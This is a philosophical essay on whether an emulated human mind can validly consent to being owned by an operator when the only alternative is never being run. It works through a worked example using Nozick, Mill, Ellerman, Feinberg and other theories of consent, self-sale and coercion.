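# Can an emulated mind validly agree to be owned when the alternative is never being run?

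## How an emulated mind could be asked to agree to ownership

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being. If someone does, it will be a file on equipment whose owner, the operator, decides whether it runs. An operator could offer to run the mind in return for owning it, which means controlling its work, its earnings and how long it runs, with no right to leave. Suppose the mind agrees because otherwise nobody would run it at all. There are at least four views of that agreement. It may be binding, like any other bargain that leaves both sides better off. It may be coerced. It may be voluntary and still exploit the mind. Or existence may not be something one person can offer another on such terms.

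Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation only if it also reproduces, at some chosen level of biological detail, the internal causes of those outputs. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can write in the diarist's style. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make something up, but an emulation would find the memory or report that there isn't one. An emulation's agreement to be owned might be treated as consent because it comes from the same kind of process that would have led the person herself to agree, whereas the diary model's agreement would be a guess at what the diarist would write.

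Current research is a long way from emulating a mind that could be asked to agree to anything. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed and fed. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that only the wiring and the number of contacts between cells in the fly's brain model came from measurement, and that the modellers predicted the rest or set it to one value for the whole brain. For mice and humans, Zanichelli and colleagues put comprehensive emulation at the proof-of-concept stage.

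An emulation that is not running is a saved state, a file that records the condition of every modelled part of the brain at one moment. It has no experiences. When an operator loads the file onto suitable hardware, the hardware repeatedly computes the next state from the current one and any incoming signals. This produces a running mind, called an instance. One saved state can start any number of instances, which are identical at first, with the same memories and opinions, and diverge as different things happen to them. Operators can also save an instance while it runs. In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an economy run by emulations, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) estimates that emulations could afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own experience. Leaving a saved state unstarted, stopping an instance but keeping the file, and stopping an instance and deleting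 the file are therefore different things to do to someone.

All of this assumes that an instance is someone who can fare well or badly. People will doubt that, but their doubt doesn't help an operator who relies on consent, because if nobody is there, nobody can agree to anything.

### Why an operator would ask

Starting an emulated mind takes hardware, which costs money. Unlike a child, an emulation needs no upbringing or schooling, so a copy of a trained accountant can do accounts on its first day. Investors therefore have a reason to pay for minds much as they pay for machines, and to want their money back.

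In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson imagines an upload (his word then for an emulation) who is a contract lawyer and does not care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might plausibly agree if she decided that the copy would find its life "worth living", meaning better to have had than not. Since the copy can earn a lawyer's wages, this depends on whether those wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are far enough above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its new brain and body and might still find life worth living while it repays the loan. In a note, Hanson adds that the lender could be the original or anyone else, and that the arrangement might share more risk than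 a simple loan does, "more like a joint investment".

The lawyer's test sets a minimum for the copy's life but doesn't address how the two sides divide whatever lies above it. A five-year loan meets that minimum. If the work is bearable, so does a fifty-year loan, or a contract that gives the investor everything above running costs for as long as the copy runs. Hanson did not draw that last conclusion. He expected uploads to dread pirates who would steal copies and torture them into working as slaves, and he warned that treating uploads as property "might be especially unwise". But his warning about property was about keeping the peace, because slaves and sharply segregated classes have rebelled, while groups who live and trade among everyone else rarely do. Someone who thinks ownership is wrong even when it is peaceful has to find a fault in the lawyer's test or add something to it.

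Hanson concedes that many uploads, perhaps most, would not accept the lawyer's reasoning, but a few who did would be enough to drive wages down. They would keep making copies until wages in their trade had fallen to about the lowest that any of them would work for. Lenders would help by seeking out capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values", who are the most likely to repay. In the later book, Hanson expects almost all wages to end up within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an emulation's hardware and utilities. He concludes that slavery would be possible but that low wages would remove most of the profit. If he is right, ownership is most tempting early on, while emulations are scarce and earn much more than they cost.

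Both works assume that emulation will arrive before human-level artificial intelligence, since otherwise there might be little paid work for emulations to do. That order now looks doubtful, but the moral question still arises if even one emulated mind could earn more than it costs to run.

In the economy that Hanson forecast in 2016, people typically ask an em (his later word for an emulation) with an established role for approval before copying her. She can first find out what job the copy would do, where it would live and who its friends would be. Each copy learns its role only after the copying, so she should be willing to take on any of the roles herself. Ems may also allow others to store archive copies of them. Someone can later wake an archived copy and offer it a new life, and if it declines, its hosts might retire it or end it, as it had previously agreed. Hanson presents this as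 a likely custom and does not claim that the law would require it. He notes that many legal regimes could cover the making of ems.

An operator could retire an emulated mind to a slower speed instead of stopping it. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulated mind is roughly proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. A mind running at a thousandth of human speed would therefore cost about a thousandth as much as one running at human speed. It would keep running, but would experience very little in a calendar year.

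### Four occasions for the agreement

In one of Hanson's scenes, a lawyer agrees to be copied, and in another, archived ems hear offers of new lives. Neither is quite an agreement to be owned, but the scenes differ in who answers and what happens if they refuse. An ownership agreement could arise on four occasions.

1. A living person signs before the scan.
2. A running emulation agrees on behalf of a copy that does not exist yet.
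3. The operator starts a saved state, asks it, and stops it if it refuses.
4. The operator tells a mind that is already running to sign or be stopped.

A person who signs before the scan can take her time, hire a lawyer and compare operators, but she has no experience of the life she is signing for. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so early signers would be making arrangements for after their biological lives end. Hanson set a small precedent in the 1994 essay by suggesting that cryonics patients (people who arrange to have their bodies frozen at death in the hope of later revival) might want to give explicit permission to become uploads. Permission to be scanned and started is much less than permission to be owned, but a form could easily combine the two.

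A running emulation deciding for her copy knows exactly what being an emulation is like, but she also has the least to lose. In the lawyer's case, the original keeps the spouse and the job, and the copy gets the debt. Hanson's later picture narrows this gap, because an em who must be ready to wake up in any of the roles has a reason to bargain hard for all of them. This works only if she doesn't know which role will be hers. An original who knows she will stay free is agreeing on someone else's behalf, even if that person has all her memories.

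The saved state cannot answer until the operator starts it, so the offer goes to a running instance with a few minutes or hours of life of its own. Refusing ends that instance's life but leaves the saved file unchanged. How bad this is depends on how one thinks about copies. Hanson compares two attitudes to a copy that fails and loses its hardware. Some would see a death, while others would see something not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, because only what happened since the last copy is lost. He expects evolution among emulations to favour the more relaxed attitude, but even if he is right, its spread would not show that it is correct.

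A mind that is already running and must sign or be stopped has much more to lose, perhaps years of memories and friendships if the operator has no recent saved copy. This case is the most like an ordinary threat and the easiest to explain with theories of coercion. Hanson's uploads can also lose their brains and bodies when they run out of money, but here the operator could demand a signature even from a mind that covers its own running costs.

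Never being run is the alternative that makes consent seem worth having, but no one who is asked on any of the four occasions faces it, because anyone who can answer already exists. The living signer and the running original will have existed whatever they say, and the later instance whose existence depends on their answer has not spoken. The woken instance and the threatened one do speak for themselves, but for them refusing means being stopped, not never having been started.

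### Ines and the two contracts

Suppose a clinic scanned Ines's brain when she died, and a company now holds the saved state. Starting her costs 1,200 units of currency, and running her costs 60 a month. Her work earns 100 a month, which leaves 40 a month once she is running. These proportions are not extreme by Hanson's standards, since she earns well under four times what she costs to run.

The company could start Ines under either of two contracts. Under Contract A, the company owns her and keeps the 40 for as long as she runs, and she may not leave. Contract B is a loan that she repays at 25 a month for 60 months, after which she is free.

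| | Contract A (ownership) | Contract B (loan) |
|---|---|---|
| Company receives each month | 40, for as long as she runs | 25, for 60 months |
| Ines keeps each month | 0 | 15 for 60 months, then 40 |
| Company has its 1,200 back after | 30 months | 48 months |
| Company's total after 5 years | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Company's total after 10 years | 4,800 | 1,500 |
| Ines's total after 10 years | 0 | 3,300 |
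| Can she leave? | Never | After 60 months |

The company offers only A and will not run Ines if she turns it down. She would judge her life under A worth living, meaning good on balance for her, and her life under B much better.

Under contract B, repaying 1,200 at 25 a month for five years works out at an interest rate of about 9 per cent a year, which many lenders would accept on a safe loan. This loan may not be safe, because Ines's trade might collapse in the second year, and by then the company would have recovered more of its money under A. The company may also have limited hardware and another saved state ready to accept A, in which case lending to Ines means giving up 900 over the first five years. These are real reasons to prefer A, but on the figures given B would not lose money.

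The same numbers apply on all four occasions, but the bargaining changes. If Ines signed while she was alive, the company knows her answer before it spends anything. If it starts her in order to ask, it spends the 1,200 first and can't recover it whatever she answers. After that, stopping her saves the company 60 a month but loses it 100. It would then do better to run her under B, or under almost any terms that cover her costs, than to carry out its threat, unless it can give her hardware to someone more profitable or wants a reputation for never backing down. Ines may not know this.

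Suppose she says yes to A. We can ask whether she agreed, whether her agreement was valid, and whether the company may act on it. People who argue about cases like hers often confuse these questions.

Whether Ines agreed is mostly a question of fact. It depends on whether she understood the terms, whether the words came from her or from software that someone had adjusted, and whether the speaker was this Ines or an earlier one. Whether her agreement was valid is a moral question, and in court also a legal one, about whether it gave the other party a permission or a right that it did not have before. Someone who signs away a house at gunpoint has in a plain sense agreed, and may have read every clause, but the gunman still has no right to the house.

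Whether an agreement is valid also doesn't settle what the company may do. A lender can hold a valid promise of repayment and still act badly by enforcing it the week the borrower is bereaved. An act can also be permissible without consent, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious stranger. The company might likewise be permitted to start Ines without asking her, though that depends partly on whether starting a saved mind is more like creating someone or rescuing her. Even so, that permission would not entitle the company to keep her.

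Contract A also combines several permissions that are usually separate: to start Ines, set her work, take what she earns, stop her, and refuse to let her leave. Most people let an employer set their work but would never agree to be kept from quitting. Ines's agreement could be valid for this month's work without binding her to stay if she wants to leave five years later.

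## The view that the agreement is valid

One argument that Ines's agreement to Contract A binds her permanently, and not only for this month's work, has six steps.

1. Nobody has a right to be run.
2. The company may therefore decline to run Ines.
3. Under Contract A she gets a life that she values and would not otherwise have.
4. She understands the terms and says yes, and nobody has lied to her or tampered with her mind.
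5. A person may trade away what is hers, and Ines's work, earnings and freedom to leave are hers.
6. So her agreement binds her, and the company may hold her to it.

The first step is easiest to accept for a file that has never been run, since a company that doesn't run it makes no one worse off. The third step is the test that Hanson's lawyer applied to her copy, and Ines passes it.

People who think the company coerces Ines object to the fourth step because she could understand every clause and still say yes only because the company had left her no real choice. People who think the company exploits her may accept all six steps but deny that a company free to turn her away is also free to offer her whatever terms she will take. Those who think nobody can charge for existence deny that the third step describes a trade, because in their view her being alive cannot count as what the company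 gives in exchange. Others reject the fifth step because they object to any sale of oneself, whatever the seller gets for it.

### Nozick on choosing between bad options

Someone can admit that Ines has only one bearable option and still call her choice voluntary. The best-known argument for this is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a state that does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. Nozick has to answer the objection that a worker with no other way to eat doesn't really choose his job.

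Nozick argues that whether a worker who must take a job or starve chooses voluntarily depends on what limited his options. If nature limited them, the choice is voluntary, just as someone can voluntarily walk to a place he would rather fly to unaided. If other people did, it depends on whether they had the right to act as they did. Nozick imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry, and who agree on how desirable each of the others is, from A down to Z. The two As marry each other. Each B would have preferred an A but marries the other B, and so on down the list, until the two Zs can marry only each other or nobody. Each Z would have preferred any of the other twenty-five. Nozick says the Zs still marry voluntarily, because everyone above them acted within their rights. He applies the same reasoning to the worker.

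Ines is in the same position as Nozick's Z. Illness killed her, other operators gave their hardware to other minds, her family spent their savings elsewhere, and the company preferred Contract A to Contract B. If all of these people acted within their rights, Nozick would call her agreement voluntary. On his account, it doesn't matter that A is harsh or that B would also have repaid the company. Critics such as Serena Olsaretti, however, think that having no acceptable alternative can be enough to make a choice non-voluntary.

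Nozick does care who had a right to do what, and in Ines's case that is unclear in two places. One is who owns the file. Suppose her sister offers to run her without asking for anything in return, and the company refuses to hand over the saved state. The company has then taken away Ines's best option, and whether her agreement is voluntary depends on whether a company can own a scan of somebody's brain. Nozick's test can't settle that, because nobody can apply it until they know who owns the scan.

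The company's power to stop Ines also affects whether her agreement is valid. If she signs before the scan, the company would only have declined to run her had she refused. If it starts her first, makes the offer and stops her when she refuses, it does something to her. Similarly, a surgeon may turn a patient away, but he may not open her chest and then demand payment to finish. If stopping a running mind against her will violates her rights, the company has limited Ines's options by threatening something it has no right to do, and on Nozick's own account her agreement is not voluntary. Someone who thinks losing an hour-old copy matters little won't be troubled by this, at least until the instance has been running for years. The argument for validity is therefore strongest if Ines signs before the scan, even though she then knows least about the life she is agreeing to.

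### The right to sell oneself

Even a voluntary sale is invalid if nobody may sell the thing in question, but Nozick thinks people may sell their freedom. Near the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asks whether a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery and answers, "I believe that it would." His answer builds on what he calls his nonpaternalistic position, which he sets out much earlier in the book. It holds that a person may do anything to himself, or let someone else do it, unless he has acquired an obligation to a third party not to.

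The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) objects to reading him this way. It discusses a passage in which people sell shares in their rights over themselves until somebody else has a majority, and it reads the passage as an allegory of how state power grows. It adds that slavery could not be compatible with Nozick's conception of rights as side-constraints, which are limits on how others may treat a person, even for the sake of a greater good. That may be a fair account of the allegory, but Nozick's remark about slavery comes from a different chapter and isn't allegorical. Slavery by consent doesn't obviously contradict side-constraints either, since a constraint that Ines can lift for one company still holds against everyone else.

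Nozick says a free system would also let people permanently commit never to sell themselves. If Ines had done that before her death, the company could not rely on her consent afterwards. Nozick also says that some things people may choose for themselves "no one may choose for another", so a signature from Ines's husband would not be valid.

This account depends heavily on Ines's agreement. Nozick considers a rule under which people could do what they liked to others as long as they paid full compensation, which means leaving them no worse off than before. He objects partly because this would give all the gains from the exchange to whoever imposes it. The company therefore couldn't start Ines without asking, keep her 40 a month and defend this by saying that she is glad to be alive. Once she agrees, he has no objection to the price. He says that nobody has an acceptable theory of where a fair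 price lies between the least a seller would take and the most a buyer would pay. On this view, a contract that gives the company everything above Ines's running costs is as valid as one that divides the gains more evenly.

The idea of a binding self-sale is far older than Nozick. David Ellerman's *Inalienable Rights* collects defences of it in order to argue against them. Roman law recognised the enslavement of a free person over twenty who let himself be sold to share the price. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf thought that a man could offer himself as a servant for life. The servant would owe his master constant labour and all his earnings, and the master would owe him his keep for life. The financial terms of Contract A are similar. But Pufendorf's master could not end the servant's life to save on his upkeep, while the company can stop running Ines whenever it likes.

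John Locke held that a man has no power over his own life and so cannot give anyone else that power by agreement, but he accepted that people could sell themselves into what he called drudgery. By his standard, Contract A is void as written but might be valid if the company gave up the right to stop Ines. The English jurist William Blackstone saw service for life as the same subjection that every apprentice accepts for seven years. His comparison makes it harder to accept a loan that takes Ines 60 months to work off while rejecting one that takes her 600.

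The history also shows that an agreement can be called voluntary when it hardly is. Ellerman notes that in the decade before the American Civil War, six states had laws allowing a free Black person to become a slave voluntarily, and that an 1859 Louisiana law let free people of colour choose a master for life. Nozick could reject those agreements and keep his view of self-sale, because others had narrowed the signers' options by violating their rights.

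### The patient who agrees to surgery

A patient with a ruptured appendix signs a consent form because she will die otherwise. Nobody thinks that the surgeon has assaulted her. If anything, having such a good reason to consent seems to make her consent stronger. The forum post *3. Uploading* suggests that people would refuse to be uploaded into slavery, except perhaps if it were their only way to escape death. Ines has that reason. Defenders of Contract A can say that anyone who rejects Ines's consent because she had no decent alternative must reject the patient's as well.

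Defenders of the agreement are right that consent can survive the lack of a decent alternative. But the patient and Ines are permitting different things. The patient lets the surgeon cut her, and the cutting saves her. Running Ines doesn't require anyone to own her, since she would run just as well under Contract B. The patient's consent to surgery corresponds to Ines's permission to be started. Contract A is more like the surgeon's bill, because it sets what she gives in return.

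Suppose the surgeon set the same terms as the company and would operate only if the patient worked for him unpaid for the rest of her life and never left. Far fewer people would say that her signature makes the agreement valid. Those who would say so probably already believed that people can sell themselves, so the comparison gives them no new reason to believe it.

Patients can also change their minds. Someone who agrees to six rounds of chemotherapy may stop after two. She may owe the hospital for those two, but it cannot force a third on her just because she signed a form. If Ines's consent works like a patient's, she can leave whenever she likes, though she may still owe the company what it spent on starting her.

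### Mill's objection

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defends people's freedom to run their own lives, even badly, but makes an exception for selling oneself into slavery. He argues that a person's free choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable or at least endurable, and that his good is generally best served by letting him pursue it in his own way. A man who sells himself gives up all his later choices, which defeats the purpose of respecting his choices. Mill concludes that it is "not freedom" to be "allowed to alienate his freedom". After the sale, the man's staying with his master is no longer evidence that he finds the arrangement endurable, because he can't leave.

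Mill was thinking of someone who would otherwise be free. A man of thirty who sells himself loses perhaps forty years in which he could have done as he liked. Ines will never be run if she turns down Contract A, so signing takes no such years from her. As an owned emulation, she might still choose her friends and what to read in the evenings. Mill's complaint that selling oneself defeats its own purpose is therefore very weak in her case at the moment she signs.

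Mill's argument regains its force when the company enforces the contract. Suppose that in the fifth year Ines wants to leave. She is already running and can support herself, so she could live independently if the company let her go. She now has a freedom to lose, and the company is asking a court to take it away because of something she agreed to five years earlier. If the court respects people's choices for Mill's reason, it has reason to respect her present choice to leave.

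Mill's point about evidence is also sound. In agreeing, Ines predicts that an owned life will be bearable. If she were free to leave, each month she stayed would be further evidence that she was right. Under Contract A she can't leave, so the company learns nothing from her staying.

Defenders of validity have a strong reply. The company can also foresee what may happen in the fifth year. If it expects a court to release Ines, it may never start her, and a rule meant to protect her freedom would then deprive her of the only life on offer. She is worth the company's 1,200 because she can bind herself.

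Mill thinks that hardly any agreement should leave people with no freedom to go back on it, but he makes an exception for agreements about "money or money's worth". He also reports Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that the law should never enforce a contract for personal service beyond a limited time. Mill finds Humboldt's grounds too simple, because someone who has encouraged others to rely on a promise owes them something even if the law lets him off. A court following Mill could therefore require Ines to repay 1,200 with interest but refuse to make her stay. If she can earn her 100 a month elsewhere, she can repay the debt, and the company loses only what it hoped to collect after the debt was repaid.

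The defenders' reply still works if nobody would run Ines in return for a debt. In that case, anyone who follows Mill has to accept that she will not be run. Mill might have accepted this. He writes that the necessities of life continually require people to accept limits on their freedom, but not to give it up. He also thought that people may not create a life on just any terms. Writing about parents, he calls it a crime against a child to bring it into existence without at least "the ordinary chances of a desirable existence". The company could argue that Ines meets that standard because she values her life under A, but most people would not say she has ordinary chances if she may never change that life and someone else may end it at any time.

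### Ellerman's objection

Ellerman observes that few philosophers would allow people to sell themselves, but that hardly any have a theory that explains why not. In 1982 he published a spoof defence of slavery contracts under a pseudonym to show how superficial the usual objections were. His own objection is that people cannot in fact hand themselves over to a buyer.

When someone lends a neighbour a car, the neighbour decides where it goes and answers for what he does with it. Someone who tries to hand himself over in the same way still decides whether to do as he is told. Ellerman says that the most he can do is obey, and that the law then treats his obedience as if it were the transfer. In another paper, Ellerman (2018) says that people "cannot (not 'shouldn't' but can't)" hand over factual responsibility for what they do. Burczak (2021) discusses the argument using the case of Rick, who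 agrees to take part in a robbery. Even if Rick promised to follow orders, a court would still convict him because he acted freely.

The same would be true of Ines. If the company told her to falsify a client's accounts and she did it, investigators would ask why she hadn't refused, which nobody would ask about a spreadsheet. Contract A calls her the company's property, but when something goes wrong, everyone treats her as a person who made a decision.

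What Ines is offered makes no difference to Ellerman's objection. Nobody can deliver next Tuesday to a buyer, however much the buyer offers. If Ines cannot hand over her agency, she cannot hand it over in exchange for her life either. Mill's objection is weakest when Ines has no other life to lose, but Ellerman's doesn't depend on what she would have had otherwise.

Ellerman's argument is vulnerable to a change of wording. Suppose that Contract A drops the word "own" and Ines promises to do the work she is given, hand over her earnings and never leave. People do obey orders for years at a time, so she can keep this promise. She can also hand over money, and the company can hold her file and switch off its own hardware. Ellerman has shown that Ines does not become a thing when she signs, but the company may not care as long as it gets her work and her 40 a month. The dispute is then about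 whether a court should enforce her promise, and on that question Mill's fifth-year case is a stronger argument than Ellerman's.

Ellerman has a reply, but it also rules out ordinary employment, a result he calls controversial. He thinks employment contracts fail for the same reason, since employees who rent themselves out by the hour don't hand over their agency either. Anyone who rejects Contract A on his grounds must either explain why a normal job is different or accept that it is invalid too. On his view, Ines could repay her loan under Contract B as a self-employed accountant, but she could not validly take a salaried job to do it.

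Emulation also raises a new difficulty for the older arguments. Ellerman traces his idea to the Roman philosopher Seneca, who wrote that a master has power over a slave's body while the slave's mind remains independent. But Ines's mind is in the company's file. Burczak quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who reasons that people cannot transfer the right to control something if they cannot transfer control of it. No human being can hand over control of her body in that sense, but an operator might be able to rewrite an emulation until she wanted whatever the operator wanted.

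Barnett's argument would not protect Ines if the company rewrote her. Ellerman's might, because if she then falsified the accounts, the company would be responsible. The company would have removed her agency rather than received it from her, and agreeing to this would be closer to consenting to her own death than to taking a job. Locke would have called such an agreement void, while Nozick's rule that people may let others do anything to them would allow it. Contract A does not give the company the power to rewrite her, although an owner might well assume that it does.

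### The dying child

The six steps also apply to people with no connection to emulation. The libertarian economist Walter Block has defended the validity of such agreements for decades. C4SS's *Walter Block*, an attack on him, describes a case he put forward in 1969, in which a man can pay for his wife's million-dollar operation only by selling himself into slavery. Kinsella (2025), in *A Tour Through Walter Block's Oeuvre*, describes Block's usual example, in which a father's son will die without expensive treatment. A sadistic rich man will pay for the treatment if the father becomes his slave. The son has no right to the rich man's money, the rich man may keep it, the father understands the terms, and he wants his son's life more than his own freedom. If Ines's agreement binds her, it is hard to see why the father's doesn't bind him.

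On this view, a father who sold himself to get his son treated would still be bound after the boy recovered, or if the treatment failed and the boy died a month later. A company that held the only cure for a childhood disease could make the same offer to every parent who couldn't pay. The one exception is that Nozick's permission lapses when someone has obligations to third parties, so a father with other children to support may not be free to sell himself.

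The company might instead ask to own the child in return for curing her. This is closer to Ines's case, since the person who gets the life is also the one who would be owned. Defenders of validity can reject this deal because Nozick doesn't let one person choose for another, and Mill makes a similar point about fathers who treat their children's affairs as their own. But their objection depends only on the child being too young to sign. If she were twenty and agreed, they would have to let the company own her.

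Block accepts what this implies for the father. He can point out that forbidding the sale does nothing to cure the son, and that the father is better placed than a legislator to decide what his son's life is worth to him. Few people agree, even among libertarians. Kinsella (2022), in *Thoughts on Walter Block on Voluntary Slavery*, says he has long argued that no one can sell himself into slavery by contract. Econlib's *Walter Block Defends His Academic Freedom* (2020) reports Block as saying that very few libertarian intellectuals agree with him, though the post's writer does.

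Defenders of validity who don't want to follow Block can try to distinguish the two cases. They can say that a sick child has a claim to other people's help, so whoever holds the cure does wrong by withholding it, while a file has no such claim. They could then reject the father's bargain and still accept Ines's. But Ines lived and died, and the company can bring her back with all her memories for 1,200. That makes her seem a good deal like a patient, and if she is one, she has the same claim to help as the child and the argument fails.

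## The view that the agreement is coerced

Anyone who says the company coerces Ines has to show that its proposal is more like a robber's than a shopkeeper's. Both tell people what will happen if they don't pay, but nobody thinks a shopkeeper coerces his customers.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. Both definitions compare the person's situation with another, which philosophers call the baseline. If a robber had stayed at home, his victim would still have both his money and his life, so refusing the robber leaves the victim worse off. A customer who rejects a shopkeeper's price is no worse off, because she leaves with whatever she brought.

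Much of the modern debate goes back to Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". He describes two baselines for telling threats from offers, the course of events people would normally expect and the course that morality requires. The two usually agree. A robbery victim, for example, neither expects nor deserves to be shot for keeping his money. In Nozick's best-known case they differ. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave normally expects, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave.

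Nozick's rule is to use whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal prefers. The slave prefers the treatment that morality requires, so the owner's proposal is a threat. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, where the preferred baseline is the usual course of events. A supplier normally sells an addict a dose for $20, but one day he demands that the addict also do something unpleasant. Morality may require the supplier to sell no drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the demand is a threat.

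Under Nozick's rule, the company threatens Ines if either baseline has her running, that is, if operators normally keep running the minds they start or if they ought to.

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) argues that the slave owner makes an offer, because nobody can threaten a person with something that was going to happen anyway. He judges a proposal only against what the person could expect to happen without it. In another case of Nozick's, a swimmer is drowning in a remote lake, and a passing boatman will save him for $10,000. Most people would call this a threat, even though the swimmer would have drowned if the boat had never come. Feinberg thinks this is because boatmen generally rescue people, so the swimmer can expect a rescue once the boat is within shouting distance. If boatmen were generally pirates, he says, the same proposal would be an offer.

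Feinberg's test is awkward for emulations because operators have no general practice yet, and the first operators will establish one. If they stop every mind that refuses to sign, later minds will expect to be stopped for refusing, and the demand to sign will count as an offer under the test, even though it was a threat to the earlier minds.

Alan Wertheimer avoids this result by defining coercion in moral terms. In his 1987 book on coercion, he asks whether the proposal is wrongful and whether the person had a reasonable alternative to giving in. Kiener phrases the second question as whether the victim was entitled to give in. For example, someone may damage a car to save his own arm but may not kill a stranger to save his flowers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also thinks that several baselines can be useful and that the choice among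 them depends on what is at issue.

Ines easily meets the second part of Wertheimer's test, since her alternative is not being run. Whether the agreement is coerced therefore depends on whether the company would wrong her by doing what it says it will do if she refuses.

### What refusing does to Ines

The company will say that Contract A is obviously an offer. Nobody else is going to run Ines, so the baseline is never being run, and she would rather be run. If she turns the contract down, she is no worse off than that baseline.

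But if the company has woken her to ask, never being run is no longer possible. If she refuses, the company will be stopping a person who is already running.

Feinberg analyses proposals by splitting them into two conditional statements. The company's proposal to a running Ines becomes:

1. If you sign, we will keep running you.
2. If you do not sign, we will stop you.

Suppose the company has no duty to keep running her. In the first statement, it then promises her something she had no claim to, and in the second it describes what it was free to do anyway, so the proposal is an offer. But if the company does have a duty to keep running her, it is promising her only what it already owes her and saying that it will take that away, so the same proposal is a threat.

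In Feinberg's example, a parent who says "clean up your room and I'll give you $5" is making an offer. But if the parent had already promised the child the $5, and the child was counting on it, the same sentence is a threat to break the promise. Ines might be in a similar position. If she paid the clinic to run her after her death, and the company took on the clinic's obligations along with its files, then "sign or we will stop you" is a threat, whatever one's view of the ethics of making minds.

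If nobody promised her anything, the case for a duty rests on the fact that the company started her. A ferryman may not throw a passenger overboard for refusing to sign a new contract. The company can object that the passenger was safe before he boarded, while Ines was not safe anywhere before it woke her. But a ferryman who pulls a drowning man out of the sea may not throw him back either, even though the man would be no worse off than before the rescue. So the duty does not seem to depend on the person having been better off before.

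That duty has limits, since the ferryman may put the man ashore at the next port. The company could similarly offer to host Ines at cost for a few months while she looks for another operator. Her work more than covers her running costs, so this would not be charity. On this view, "sign or we will stop you tonight" is a threat, but "sign, or find another operator by the spring" may not be. The difference disappears if the company won't let her take her file, because then she can't move to another operator.

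People who think that making a mind creates a parent's duties will want the company to do much more than this. Others will say that even a modest duty makes companies less willing to start any minds. If so, that is a reason to keep the duty small, but it doesn't show that a company may start a mind and then stop her for refusing to be owned.

The company might instead argue that stopping Ines is no great loss to her, particularly if it saves her state and keeps the file. Zimmerman agrees that a threat must be serious to coerce anyone, and a robber who says "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" normally coerces nobody. He measures seriousness by how much better it is for the victim to comply than to refuse. For Ines, that is how much better an owned life is than being stopped, which is also the benefit the company claims to give her. The company therefore can't maintain both that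 it gives her something immensely valuable and that she could easily turn it down.

The company's position has an old precedent. Feinberg describes a conqueror who will spare a captured soldier if the soldier swears lifelong allegiance to him. Thomas Hobbes believed the conqueror was entitled to kill his prisoner, which makes sparing him a favour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Hobbes also held that "covenants extorted by fear are valid", at least when someone makes one to save his life and no sovereign forbids it. Most people now think the conqueror had no right to kill a prisoner and so was threatening him. A company that claims the right to stop Ines whenever it likes relies on the same kind of premise as Hobbes.

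The company may also be bluffing, since it would usually lose money by stopping her. The proposal is still just as much a threat if she believes it, in the same way that robbing someone with an unloaded gun is still robbery.

### Offers that leave no real choice

If the company has no duty to keep running Ines, its proposal is an offer rather than a threat, but some philosophers think that offers can coerce too. In Feinberg's main example, a woman's child will die without an operation that she can't afford, and a millionaire will pay for it if she becomes his mistress. He did not cause the illness or set the surgeon's price, and Feinberg says that he gives her a new option without removing any. But she has no more real choice than if a gunman had threatened to shoot the child. Feinberg concludes that the offer both increases her freedom and coerces her.

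He thinks an offer is coercive when the alternative to accepting it is intolerable, and that how coercive it is depends partly on how much worse that alternative would be. If a firm in Houston lures a man from a comfortable job in New York by paying him $3,000 a year more, it does not coerce him, because the man is choosing between two good things.

Ines presumably finds being stopped intolerable, but it is harder to say how Feinberg would classify her life under Contract A. He treats a choice between two evils as the standard case of a coercive offer, and calls a choice between an evil and a good only impurely coercive, because the person might have taken the good option willingly. Ines judges that her owned life would be good on balance, which makes hers an impure case. But if she compares that life with an ordinary free one, being owned is an evil and her case is standard. Feinberg relies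 on her own judgment of the options, which depends on what she compares them with, so his theory needs a baseline here too.

Feinberg also separates coercion from invalid consent. He thinks coercion always makes consent less voluntary, but that consent usually remains valid if the proposer found the person already in trouble, and usually fails if he put her there to exploit her. If Ines signs while she is dying, her illness has put her in that position and the company has only taken advantage of it. If the company wakes her to ask, it cannot say it found her facing the choice, because she faced no choice until it started her. It could reply that it didn't take her out of a better situation, unlike someone who pushes a man into a river and then sells him a rope. But Feinberg excuses the opportunist because he played no part in creating the victim's position, and the company did play a part.

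Feinberg thinks the same consent can be valid for one purpose and not for another. The mother's agreement would protect the millionaire from a charge of rape. But if she promised to be his mistress permanently and left after the operation, he thinks the law should not hold her to the promise, because the terms were harsh and one-sided and she had no other way to save the child. Similarly, Ines's agreement might give the company a defence for having started her and set her to work without binding her to stay.

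Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, criticises Nozick for defining voluntary choice in terms of other people's rights. In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), she argues that a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. Daisy, for example, is free to leave Desert City but stays because she would die in the surrounding desert. Wendy can't leave Wired City because an electric fence keeps everyone in, but the city has everything she wants and she has no wish to leave. Olsaretti says that only Wendy stays voluntarily.

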